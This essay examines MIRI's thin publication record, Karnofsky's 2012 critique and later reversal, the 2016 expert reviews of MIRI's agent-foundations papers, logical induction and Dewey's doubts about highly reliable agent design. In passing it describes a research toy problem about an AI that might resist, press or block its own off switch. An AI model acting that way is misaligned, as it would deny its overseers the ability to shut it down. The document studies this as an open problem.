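# What MIRI's low publication output says about its research

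## MIRI's early record and Karnofsky's 2012 critique

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small, donor-funded nonprofit that worked for years on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of building very capable artificial intelligence that still does what people want. In 2024 it began to prioritize policy and public communication. It has published little for its budget, and from 2018 it withheld most of its new results. Funders and critics have argued for years about whether this record means the group is unproductive, its problems are hard, or something else.

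The question matters most to a donor who cannot judge the mathematics. A donor who pays for malaria nets can ask how many arrived, but one who pays for theorems about idealised reasoners and cannot assess them has to rely on other evidence, most obviously the number of papers and the opinions of people who can read them. If both look poor, the donor has to decide whether the group is wasting the money or whether good work on this subject would look just as poor to an outsider.

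### From advocacy to research

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, reviewed and funded MIRI in 2016. According to its summary, MIRI's staff mostly tried for several years to persuade people that advanced AI could be dangerous. They wrote for the public, sought to influence intellectuals and co-hosted a conference, the Singularity Summit.

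The institute turned to research over the winter of 2012–13. In November it held its first research workshop, a week-long meeting of four people. Yudkowsky was the only one on its staff; MIRI (2013) lists the others as Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley and two people from Google. In December the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University and agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations, as MIRI explained in January 2013. Most of the proceeds went into a fund for researchers on "Friendly AI", the institute's term for AI whose goals are in harmony with human ones, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter*. By the end of February MIRI was describing a "recent shift in focus" from movement-building to technical research.

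In 2016 the organisation was sixteen years old but had done full-time research for about three years. Papers per year since 2000 would be a poor measure of its research, because in most of those years hardly anyone there was trying to prove theorems. Even after the shift, few people were doing research. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that in October of that year three people ran administration and workshops, Yudkowsky planned to write up a list of open problems, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook, and Christiano was extending a result from the 2012 workshop.

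In December 2014, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) set out in full the problems MIRI meant to work on. Agent foundations is the basic theory of how an agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, should reason and decide. One of its toy problems is to write down preferences for a machine so that it shuts down when someone presses its off switch, but has no incentive to press the switch itself or to keep anyone else from pressing it. Soares and Fallenstein had no satisfactory answer.

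The largest part of the agenda is highly reliable agent design (HRAD), which seeks complete, principled descriptions of good reasoning and decision-making. Soares and Fallenstein explain the aim with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search back and forth through a tree of possible moves. No machine can build the whole tree, but the idea of it is needed to explain why a practical shortcut should work. MIRI wanted a similar description of ideal reasoning for intelligence in general.

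Much of the HRAD work up to 2016 dealt with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but take too much computation to work out. For example, an observer may have the full blueprint of a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, with one chute in and two chutes out, and still not know which chute the ball will come out of. Standard probability theory can't represent this observer's uncertainty, because it assumes that anyone who knows the blueprint also knows everything that follows from it.

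An exact count of MIRI's publications is hard to find, but a minimum can be estimated from *Revisions*, MIRI's incomplete list of papers it edited after release, because MIRI numbered its technical reports within each year. Report 8 of 2014 is dated 23 December, report 11 of 2015 is dated 12 October, and report 2 of 2016 is dated 12 September. If the numbers ran in order, MIRI issued at least eight, eleven and two reports in those years. These figures exclude some work that went straight to conferences. They also don't measure quality. MIRI later attached a warning to a 2012 paper on AI forecasts because the paper's original findings rested on an error in the data.

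According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, expected to spend $1.8 to 2 million in 2016, and held about $2.5 million in reserve. Its executive director, Nate Soares, said that a budget of $3 to 4 million would pay for nine core researchers, which suggests that the core team was smaller than nine. Most of the research staff were fairly recent hires. Dividing the 2015 spending by eleven reports gives at most $150,000 per report, including overheads. A donor cannot tell what a report is worth, and so cannot judge whether that is expensive.

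### What a thin record can mean

A short list of papers has several possible explanations, and more than one can be true at once. The group may be unproductive. Its problems may be so hard that even able people get few results. It may have picked the wrong problems, in which case more papers would not help. It may have results but explain them badly, a possibility MIRI (2016) raised after reviewers thought poorly of two papers. It may have few staff. Or it may hold results back on purpose, as MIRI did from 2018.

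Some arithmetic shows how far output alone can separate two of these explanations. The numbers are invented. A donor starts with even odds that a group is unproductive or that it is productive and working on hard problems. Suppose an unproductive group would have few papers 80% of the time, and a productive group on hard problems 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other, is 80/60, or about 1.33. The donor sees few papers and updates:

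P(unproductive | few papers) = (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 57%

That is a change of seven percentage points. If both figures are 95%, the ratio is 1 and the donor stays at 50%, however short the list is. A policy of secrecy brings the figures closer to this second case, because a group that publishes almost nothing on principle will have a short list whether it does little research or excellent research.

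With the first pair of numbers, the donor would have learned more from a long list of papers than from a short one. An unproductive group would have many papers 20% of the time and a productive one 40%, so seeing many would lower the chance that the group is unproductive from 50% to 33%. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the group is productive but working on the wrong problems. To learn more, a donor needs evidence other than the number of papers.

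### Karnofsky's case against the institute

Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, wrote in GiveWell (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and upsides but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. The following February he asked its staff to list everything they were doing. Their answers in Karnofsky (2011) include a plan for a panel of recognised experts to make sense of the literature on subjects such as diet and nutrition. Later that year, in a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, granted that the value of safety tools was hard to assess because nobody knew how far off their use might be. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

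In May 2012, Karnofsky explained at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not recommend the charity. The institute was not repeating activities that had worked before, so he could not judge it by their past success. Instead, he put heavy weight on the competence of its people and looked for outward signs of it.

The first thing Karnofsky found missing was endorsements. Given what the institute claimed was at stake, he thought a well-argued case should have won over more impressive people. Supporters pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he had seen no statement from either agreeing with the institute's specific views, and he suspected from hearing them speak that they disagreed.

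Karnofsky also saw no feedback loops that would let the institute try something, find out whether it had worked, and adjust. Its stated goals were either basic, such as a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers. He suggested that it seek endorsements or build some harmless innovation that outsiders could recognise, ideally one that would sell. The lack of such tests bothered him more because the institute's supporters seemed to think they reasoned unusually well, and he wanted to see achievements that supported this.

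Karnofsky also criticized the gap between the institute's goals and its activities. It meant to build a Friendly AI, or to develop the theory that others would need to build one, but most of its time seemed to go to posts on the discussion site Less Wrong, to "rationality training", and in Yudkowsky's case to popular books. In this context, Karnofsky wrote that its "per-person output in terms of publications seems low". The remark is one sentence in a very long post and gives no count or comparison group, so it is weak evidence by itself. It has more force alongside the point about activities, since together they suggest that papers were missing because few people were trying to write any. He also cited a theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget, as a sign of poor management.

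Karnofsky also thought the institute might be working on the wrong problem. Most software is a "tool" like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the user the best one. The institute assumed that advanced AI would be an "agent" that acts on its own conclusions, and Karnofsky could find no argument for the assumption. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would end up looking irrelevant or meaningless.

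Karnofsky disagreed with supporters who had told him that none of this mattered because, with stakes so high, even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He noted that Yudkowsky also rejected that argument, under which no track record could ever count against the institute. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about the cause to put their money in a fund reserved for it and wait.

### The replies

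Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director since November 2011, had read a draft and called the complaints either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but never answered in clear writing. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, he listed what had changed since September 2011. The institute had produced very few peer-reviewed publications before then, and he said it would produce more in 2012 than in all earlier years combined, though that was a low bar. Its main technical result, a decision theory by Yudkowsky, still had no write-up that most researchers could follow, and Muehlhauser had hired a philosopher to produce one. He did not blame the older failures on a lack of money. He said that much of what the institute had neglected was in *Nonprofits for Dummies*, and that as an intern in 2011 he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate.

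Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of official response. He got 13,940, according to the count in the discussion of Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012). Muehlhauser agreed that the institute lacked endorsements and said it had not tried very hard to get them. He had a real defence of its activities. He said a research team needed a few million dollars a year and a pool of gifted mathematicians who cared about the problem. Until very recently the institute had had neither, so it had built a movement first. He accepted that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which worked on similar questions, published more.

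Yudkowsky responded to the tool objection by arguing that a program that only recommends plans still has to model the world, search for plans and explain them to people. Each step, he said, can go wrong in ways that call for the same specialists. He allowed that tool AI might be the right answer, but said that many respected researchers had proposed many different "obvious" solutions, so failing to discuss this one was not a sign of negligence.

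A reader of Muehlhauser's reply then asked how anyone could know that the money would not just pay for more movement-building and no real progress. Yudkowsky answered that anyone whom his writings had not convinced that he could identify good mathematical problems should probably fund the Center for Applied Rationality, a sister organisation, instead. He had never claimed to be good at managing people. His answer was candid, but it left donors with the original difficulty of judging the work.

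Karnofsky was not persuaded, and replied that the broader an organisation's mission, the more impressive it has to be as a whole, because donors have no specific product to judge it by. A group with one narrow technical aim can set expectations and let others check whether it meets them. By that standard, MIRI's turn to research in 2013 made it easier to judge and made its papers matter more.

### What Karnofsky took back in 2016

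Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) withdrew a large part of the argument. By then he was running Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell. He gave the details in a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

Karnofsky changed his mind most about endorsements. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has its experts, so if none of them backed MIRI, they probably had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to give. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues seemed mostly uninterested in MIRI's subject or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. He concluded that no academic field held the relevant expertise. In terms of the likelihood ratio, he had once thought expert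 silence much more probable if MIRI was wrong, and now thought it quite likely either way. This change removes a piece of evidence against MIRI without adding any in its favour.

Karnofsky changed his mind partly because one of his predictions failed. He had skimmed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* before its release and found its message very similar to MIRI's, but clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it drew a great deal of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that aligning an AI's values with human ones was a problem. This is decent evidence that MIRI had lost support by explaining its warnings poorly, but it has almost no bearing on MIRI's theorems.

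Karnofsky also became less concerned about missing feedback loops. Reading about the history of philanthropy and science, he repeatedly found successes, including some at Bell Labs and Xerox PARC, that owed little to quick trial and error. He still thought feedback very valuable and wanted more caution where it was missing, but he no longer treated its absence as close to disqualifying. The comparison only partly supports MIRI, since outsiders could easily recognise what Bell Labs produced. He gave the tool objection less weight, partly because he had not seen AI researchers make it and partly because newer methods seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. He also thought MIRI had become better run and more focused.

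Neither document contains praise for MIRI's mathematics. Around the same time, after asking computer scientists to read the papers, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research.

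## The 2016 expert reviews of MIRI's papers

For the reviews behind that grant, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent research, and MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months. All five were about highly reliable agent design. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with how a computer system can reason about computations like its own.

Open Philanthropy asked that the selection favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what another new hire would add. Older work might also have involved Paul Christiano, who was now one of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors, along with Dario Amodei of OpenAI, Chris Olah of Google Brain and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford. Two advisors read each of the four papers, and Open Philanthropy commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student as external reviewers. The fifth result,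 logical induction, had not yet been written up and was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a program officer for AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI's agenda should matter for safety.

The two groups of reviewers had different jobs. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, explained them in an email that Soares (2016) reproduced in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. External reviewers would judge the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and how much they added to the understanding of reasoning under limited computation. Only the advisors would judge how valuable the work was for reducing AI risk.

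Nine of the reviews are public, five by external reviewers and four by advisors. They appear without names in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

### Reflection in a proof checker

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Suppose a program may replace itself with a new version only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version will check its own replacements in the same way, so proving it safe requires showing that the proofs it accepts have true conclusions. Theorems of Gödel and Löb are an obstacle if both versions use the same logic, because a consistent system of reasonable strength cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true.

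*Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) gives a partial way round this in HOL, a family of proof assistants built on higher-order logic. It constructs a model of HOL inside HOL and uses it to derive statements of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". This requires the extra assumption that there is an inaccessible cardinal, an infinity so large that the standard axioms of set theory can't prove it exists. Each further level of trust requires one more. If n such cardinals are enough to prove a statement inside the model, the statement is true provided that n + 1 exist. A program that starts with ten levels can hand over to a successor with nine, and so on.

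The external reviewer thought highly of this work. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and said that planning it took some real conceptual leaps, although one of those people could probably finish the programming in well under a year. The reviewer added that universities could train a few more such people every year but mostly point them at other topics, so the figure of 20 partly reflects which topics are in fashion. Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on an actual self-updating program. Soares replied that a follow-up project was under way but slow, because HOL itself needed work.

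One advisor called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. This advisor expected advanced AI to reason by rules of thumb and to use logic only when it helped. The other advisor to comment found it about as promising as typical safety proposals. Soares accepted that real systems would use rules of thumb, but argued that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that doesn't work, it probably won't work well either.

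The paper is weaker evidence about MIRI's own staff, because Ramana Kumar was at the University of Cambridge and Soares wrote that MIRI had picked the paper mainly for Kumar's contributions. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Kumar and other collaborators had already formalised what it means to be provable in HOL.

### Two papers on logical uncertainty

The other two papers address two parts of the same problem. A digit of pi that is too distant to compute can't be both 3 and 5, so a sensible forecaster follows this logical constraint and gives the ten possibilities probabilities that add up to no more than 1. The forecaster may also have noticed a statistical pattern, that each digit turns up about a tenth of the time, and so give each possibility 10%. In MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016), Soares announced separate solutions for following logical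 constraints and for using statistical patterns, called the pair "perhaps our most significant results from the past year", and said that the remaining problem was to find methods that do both.

*Inductive Coherence* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, deals with the logical constraint. No program can calculate a fully coherent set of probabilities for every statement of arithmetic. Garrabrant's team therefore looked for a program that makes rough estimates and keeps improving them. They also wanted it to learn at a reasonable pace, so that if a fast program could find a pattern among the provable statements, theirs would use the same pattern not much later. They proved that such a program exists.

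Neither external reviewer was convinced that the paper pursued the right goal. One found the paper clear and the theorems apparently correct, but saw little motivation for these particular properties. The program's running time is also doubly exponential. If it takes 2^(2^n) steps to reach round n, round 5 needs about four billion steps and round 6 about 18 billion billion. Someone who has to act after a few rounds probably can't tell how close the current estimate is to the final one. This reviewer had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and thought the researchers smart but lacking in "computer science sensibilities". The reviewer warned readers to take that remark with a huge grain of salt.

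The other external reviewer was "not extremely impressed" and wanted natural examples in which the new method gives sensible probabilities and older methods don't. An advisor pointed out that the guarantee permits a program to assign probability 1 to a statement it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct that probability with more computing time.

Soares agreed about the examples and supplied one. Arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, and some older methods treat them as independent, so they give zero probability to all of them being true together and can't reason from them. He was less troubled by the running time. Solomonoff induction, the standard mathematical ideal of learning from evidence, cannot run on any computer, so for him "doubly exponential" mainly meant computable, which was progress. That is a fair answer to the complaint about speed but a poor one to the complaint about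 acting early, because a theory of reasoning with too little computation ought to cover what happens when the computation runs out.

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies statistical patterns in the results of computations. Its forecaster predicts the results of longer and longer computations and receives the answers after delays that can grow without limit. The forecaster uses predictions from a panel of experts and is meant to do about as well as the best of them.

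The paper gives a case in which the obvious method, trusting the experts with the best record so far, fails. A coin toss sets the outcome of every round in a run, and the forecaster has to predict the whole run before it gets any answers. This repeats with ever longer runs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first three runs last 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds, and the third coin lands heads. If the penalty is the squared error, an expert who always predicts heads has lost at most 110 points, while an expert who always gives even odds has lost a quarter of a point in each of 1,110 rounds, or 277.5 points. The forecaster therefore puts nearly all its trust in heads for the next 10,000 rounds, with a one-in-two chance of being wrong in every one of them.

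The remedy is to score experts only on predictions that are independent of each other, which here means one prediction per run. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that does this and proved that it eventually matches the best possible forecaster, if that forecaster is one of the experts. They could prove only very weak limits on how long this takes.

This paper got the worst reviews. One external reviewer found gaps in the central proof, including a step that treats a random quantity as fixed, and wrote that "the validity of the results cannot be established", though considerable effort could probably repair the proof. The reviewer also thought that assuming unlimited computing power was close to self-defeating, because the question arises only when computing power is limited. This reviewer estimated that a postdoc or junior professor with the right background could replicate the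 results in a couple of weeks and would need a month or two for a correct write-up. The other external reviewer thought any competent graduate student could replicate them in "a day or two".

The longer estimate is probably more reliable, because the reviewer who gave the shorter one knew of no other work on unbounded delays, while the first reviewer cited earlier results that allow them. Even a couple of weeks is a short time for one of the year's best results.

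Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, one of its authors, posted an erratum that confirmed the disputed steps, and MIRI added the clarifications to the paper. Soares rejected another objection from the reviewer who had found the gaps. The reviewer had asked why the paper didn't simply use the exponentially weighted average, a standard algorithm that shifts weight towards experts with good records. Soares answered that this method fails on the coin example, and that the paper also shows why giving less weight to old results doesn't fix the problem. The reviewer had missed the point of the example, which lends some support to MIRI's complaint that reviewers needed more time with the work.

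But Soares also agreed with "pretty much all" of the harsher review. He wrote that neither paper was particularly compelling on its own. MIRI was interested because the simplest ways of getting the two skills turned out to clash, and its attempts to reconcile them had led to logical induction.

### Two verdicts and a compromise

Open Philanthropy reported that reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, apart from the HOL paper. Vadim Kosoy's draft on "optimal predictors" received very mixed reviews, which are not public. In its summary of its advisors' discussion, Open Philanthropy compared the total reviewed output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought the same student would be substantially more productive with a supervisor.

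That comparison is damaging for an institute with a budget of about $2 million a year, but it covers only the work that was reviewed. Soares later counted ten papers directly related to MIRI's technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. Only one of the four advisors, Christiano, had reviewed logical induction, which MIRI considered more impressive than its older work.

A theorem's difficulty doesn't determine its usefulness for safety, so the research's relevance to AI risk was a separate question. The advisors generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to reducing that risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. But Open Philanthropy called its low opinion of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative". Some advisors thought that versions of the agenda could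 have significant value, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

Soares traced most of this disagreement to two beliefs. He was more pessimistic than the advisors about aligning very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of AI arrives first. These beliefs have little to do with the quality of any paper, and an expert in online learning can find a gap in a proof without special insight into either question.

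Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but decided against it mainly because of its doubts about the research. It still made a smaller grant, partly because it wasn't sure of its own assessment, which few people were clearly qualified to make. It also credited MIRI with writing in depth about the alignment problem as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did, and expected the grant to bring more researchers and a wider range of approaches into the field. MIRI had just begun a second research agenda, closer to machine learning, which might turn out better. Part of the grant was meant to thank MIRI for the time its senior staff had put into the review.

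Open Philanthropy said it could see a case for giving MIRI anywhere from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and it chose $500,000 as the best signal of its attitude. It expected to give similar amounts to strong academic grantees, but said this did not mean that MIRI's research alone was worth as much as theirs, so the size of the grant was not a rating of MIRI's papers.

### What MIRI predicted

Before the reviews came in, MIRI argued that they would not be very informative. Yudkowsky wrote that progress in AI safety mostly consists of conceptual clarity. For example, the first proposal for an AI that doesn't resist its off switch failed completely, but he counted it as progress because it showed people that there was an open problem. He thought a usable technique would probably have a very simple core, and that any reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think "Oh I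 could have thought of that." He regarded a hard-looking solution as a sign that MIRI was still flailing around.

If Yudkowsky was right, reviewers were about as likely to be unimpressed whether or not MIRI was making progress, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. But by the same argument, good reviews wouldn't count in MIRI's favor either. On his view, the admired HOL paper would be one of the less promising ones, and a donor could judge MIRI's work only by MIRI's own opinion of it.

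One advisor's reading notes provide a small test of the claim about hindsight. After reading only the abstract of the delays paper, the advisor guessed at the theorem and wrote that it was "not immediately obvious" that it should be true. The first algorithm the advisor thought of would have failed because some answers never arrive. But before reading the full paper, the advisor worked out why it helps to have the best forecaster on the panel. In the finished review, the advisor called the general idea "already obvious". So hindsight may have made the result look somewhat easier than it was, but the advisor worked out a good part of it without hindsight.

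Soares had also put numbers on his expectations, at Beckstead's request. He warned that he hadn't thought about them very hard.

| Paper | Soares's forecast for external reviews (bad / meh / good) | What the external reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar, on HOL | 25% / 65% / 10% | One review, very favourable |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | Two reviews, both lukewarm or worse |
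| Garrabrant and colleagues, on delays | 35% / 57% / 8% | Two reviews, both negative |

Together, these forecasts imply about 0.7 favourable reviews out of five, and one was favourable. Soares also predicted the complaint that the delays paper ignored standard simplifications. MIRI could fairly say that the reviews mostly matched its low-confidence predictions, and it called the criticisms reasonable.

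Soares's more specific predictions were less accurate. He gave the HOL paper a 10% chance of a good review, half the chance he gave *Inductive Coherence*, but it got the best reviews by a wide margin. He also wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if people said the delays result was incorrect, or if reviewers found serious technical flaws anywhere. One reviewer then said that the delays proof didn't establish the result, and the other was not convinced that all the arguments were rigorous. Neither called the result false, and MIRI says the erratum settles the matter. Still, the time it takes to absorb an unfamiliar research agenda doesn't explain problems with a proof's rigor.

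The HOL review also counts against the idea that outsiders need long conversations with MIRI before its work can impress them, since one reviewer with the right background was impressed after an ordinary review. MIRI's best reply is that theorem proving is an established field with its own standards, while most of MIRI's work deliberately falls between fields. This is plausible, but it means expert reviewers can reward only MIRI's most conventional work.

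### The dispute over the sample

MIRI and Open Philanthropy had not quite agreed on what the five results were. Soares had counted the two papers on logical uncertainty as one result, because their point was the clash between them. His remaining choice was a paper on the "grain of truth" problem. In game theory, a player who learns to predict an opponent needs to start by giving some probability to the strategy the opponent actually uses, which is hard to arrange when both players are reasoning about each other. A leading AI conference had accepted the paper, and Soares thought external reviewers were at least 40% likely to call it good, a higher chance than he gave any of the four they received.

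Open Philanthropy left the paper out. Soares said it had not met other criteria, and the likely reason is that it built on earlier work co-written by Christiano. That would be a sensible precaution against a conflict of interest, but it excluded the paper most likely to impress academics. The comparison with a graduate student is therefore probably too harsh for MIRI as a whole.

Donors argued about this in the autumn of 2016. Gregory Lewis, who had complained of MIRI's lack of tangible results four years earlier, agreed that the comparison seemed harsh given the selection. But he found it astonishing that MIRI had submitted technically weak papers when everyone knew the main doubt about it was technical quality. He also struggled to imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before and Dewey had put in his 100 hours. If even they were hard to persuade,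 Lewis thought, the simplest explanation was that MIRI had chosen the wrong problems or wasn't doing much good research.

Soares replied that there had been an honest misunderstanding. By giving the delays paper an 8% chance of a good review, he had meant to warn Beckstead that it contained little evidence about MIRI's technical ability. Its proof had taken less than a week. He thought Open Philanthropy had taken him to mean only that external reviewers would judge it poorly. He also blamed himself for wasting much of Dewey's time. Dewey kept asking which specific failures the research would prevent, and Soares tried to answer when he should have explained that MIRI mostly didn't choose its problems that way. Halfway through, a summary by Dewey revealed many misunderstandings. These misunderstandings make Dewey's doubts, which he set out in an essay the next year, somewhat weaker evidence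 against the research, but they also make MIRI look bad at explaining it.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who donated to MIRI that year, objected to the graduate-student comparison for another reason. He valued MIRI for stating problems precisely, and he thought the reviewers had instead graded the difficulty of its theorems. Steinhardt, one of the four advisors, replied that he and at least some other reviewers cared a great deal about whether the definitions were good. He quoted the objections that inductive coherence didn't fit the problem it was meant to model. Cotton-Barratt conceded that the reviewers had considered this, but said he was still inclined, unlike Open Philanthropy, to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt.

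Lewis bet Carl Shulman, another participant in these debates, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable to MIRI's research.

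## Open Philanthropy's 2017 reassessment

In September 2016 MIRI published *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), the result that only Christiano and Dewey had reviewed. The paper gave one method that both follows logical constraints and learns statistical patterns, which MIRI's earlier papers had achieved only separately. A year later, it was the main reason Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much more money.

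### How logical induction works

The method treats probabilities as prices in a market. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. A slow but reliable process, such as a community of mathematicians submitting computer-checked proofs, adds new theorems every day. The traders are computer programs that buy or sell shares based on past prices, and the market must accept their orders at its listed prices.

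A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues calculate these gains and losses by valuing the trader's shares under every outcome for the unsettled statements that the theorems proved so far allow. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to choose its orders on day n grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

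Suppose a market opens trading each day on a new share that pays $1 if a particular digit of pi is a 7, and the digits are so distant that no efficient program can predict them. If the price is always 15 cents, a trader that sells one share in each of 1,000 digits collects $150. If about 100 of the digits turn out to be 7s, it pays out about $100 and keeps about $50. The trader could lose 85 cents on each unsettled share, so it has to limit how many it has open at once, but it can sell more whenever mathematicians work out another digit. Its profit grows forever while its risk stays bounded. If the price is always 5 cents, a trader can profit in the same way by buying. The price of new shares therefore has to approach 10 cents over time, and each share's price moves to $1 or zero once someone has computed its digit.

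The same rule enforces logical constraints. If the market price is 60 cents each for "this digit is a 3" and "this digit is a 5", a trader can sell one of each for $1.20 and will never owe more than $1. The method also learns to answer 50% for the long runs of identical coin tosses from the delays paper.

To show that such a market exists, Garrabrant and colleagues combined all efficient traders into one "trading firm", with a limited budget for each. Every day another program searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. A statement like "I am true exactly if my price is below 50 cents" could defeat the search, since traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other. The proof avoids this problem by requiring orders to change gradually with prices, so that between a price at which the firm buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which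 it does neither.

Garrabrant and colleagues called the result a "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" account of logical uncertainty. A market can misprice the first billion digits badly and still be a logical inductor, because traders can make only a finite profit from a finite number of mistakes. They also proved that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, how long its price will take to come close to $1, since such a program could be used to decide whether any given statement is provable, which is known to be impossible. So someone who has to act early still can't tell how good the current estimate is, which was a reviewer's complaint about *Inductive Coherence*.

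Logical induction is not a safety method either. The algorithm makes no decisions, not even about what to reason about next. It also doesn't address goals, so an AI with excellent beliefs about arithmetic could still have any goal.

### Dewey's essay

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey (2017) discusses whether theorems of this kind would make AI safer. He gives his own view, not Open Philanthropy's, and expects parts of it to be wrong.

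Dewey began with the best case for HRAD he could find. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and nobody will be able to intervene in many plausible systems once they are capable enough. Designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and decide will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic. They should therefore understand reasoning deeply before they build such a system. This is a case for HRAD as basic science, and it doesn't depend on any particular failure. Basic science has often uncovered important truths that nobody could have predicted, as in the work of Maxwell, Einstein and Turing. Dewey had tried to write down more detailed cases, but he and his colleagues found them hard to understand and unpersuasive.

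He agreed that AI could have an enormous impact, that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying. But he doubted that HRAD would supply the missing understanding.

Dewey's first reason for doubt was that he had found no case in which a complete description built from axioms, the kind HRAD seeks, had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest existing work was Solomonoff induction and AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired them, but MIRI was hoping for much more than inspiration. He also thought HRAD's descriptions might require too much computation, and that practical approximations might lose the properties that made the descriptions attractive.

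Dewey allowed that precedents might be missing because few people had tried. As a test, he suggested in the comments that HRAD might help explain how a program like AlphaGo could fail, since the Go-playing program in effect estimates the results of calculations too long to carry out. A donor would have learned more from a success of this kind than from another theorem about ideal reasoners.

His second doubt was that HRAD had few strong advocates among AI researchers. He relied on the 2016 reviews, and especially on the technical advisors, whom he considered among the best-qualified outsiders. Poor communication could explain some of the indifference. But the reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately, and some had praised the HOL paper, which would be surprising if MIRI's style had simply put them off. Other topics that MIRI had promoted, such as building an AI that lets people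 correct it, had attracted academic interest.

Dewey then gave a counterexample to his own argument. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, mainly because of conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had studied it seriously. Yet it had far fewer champions among philosophers than he would have expected, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. He conceded that the same might be true of HRAD among AI researchers, but thought it less likely because he had no comparable endorsement of HRAD from people who had examined it closely. This distinction is fair, but it made his second doubt depend heavily on a few expert opinions, so one more favorable opinion could weaken it.

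Dewey's third doubt was that HRAD might be unnecessary. He thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval. Such a system could reach a harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. It could also learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and check with a human before acting. Dewey borrowed Christiano's argument that the system wouldn't need a perfect model of human values, since even a vague one is enough to tell that people don't want to be killed. If the approach did need HRAD, he expected some informative failures to appear in earlier, weaker systems. He admitted that these arguments were loose and that some dangerous failures might appear only in very capable systems.

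### What the percentages mean

Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that mature HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI if they did little other alignment work. He lowered the estimate to about 10% after accounting for other alignment work.

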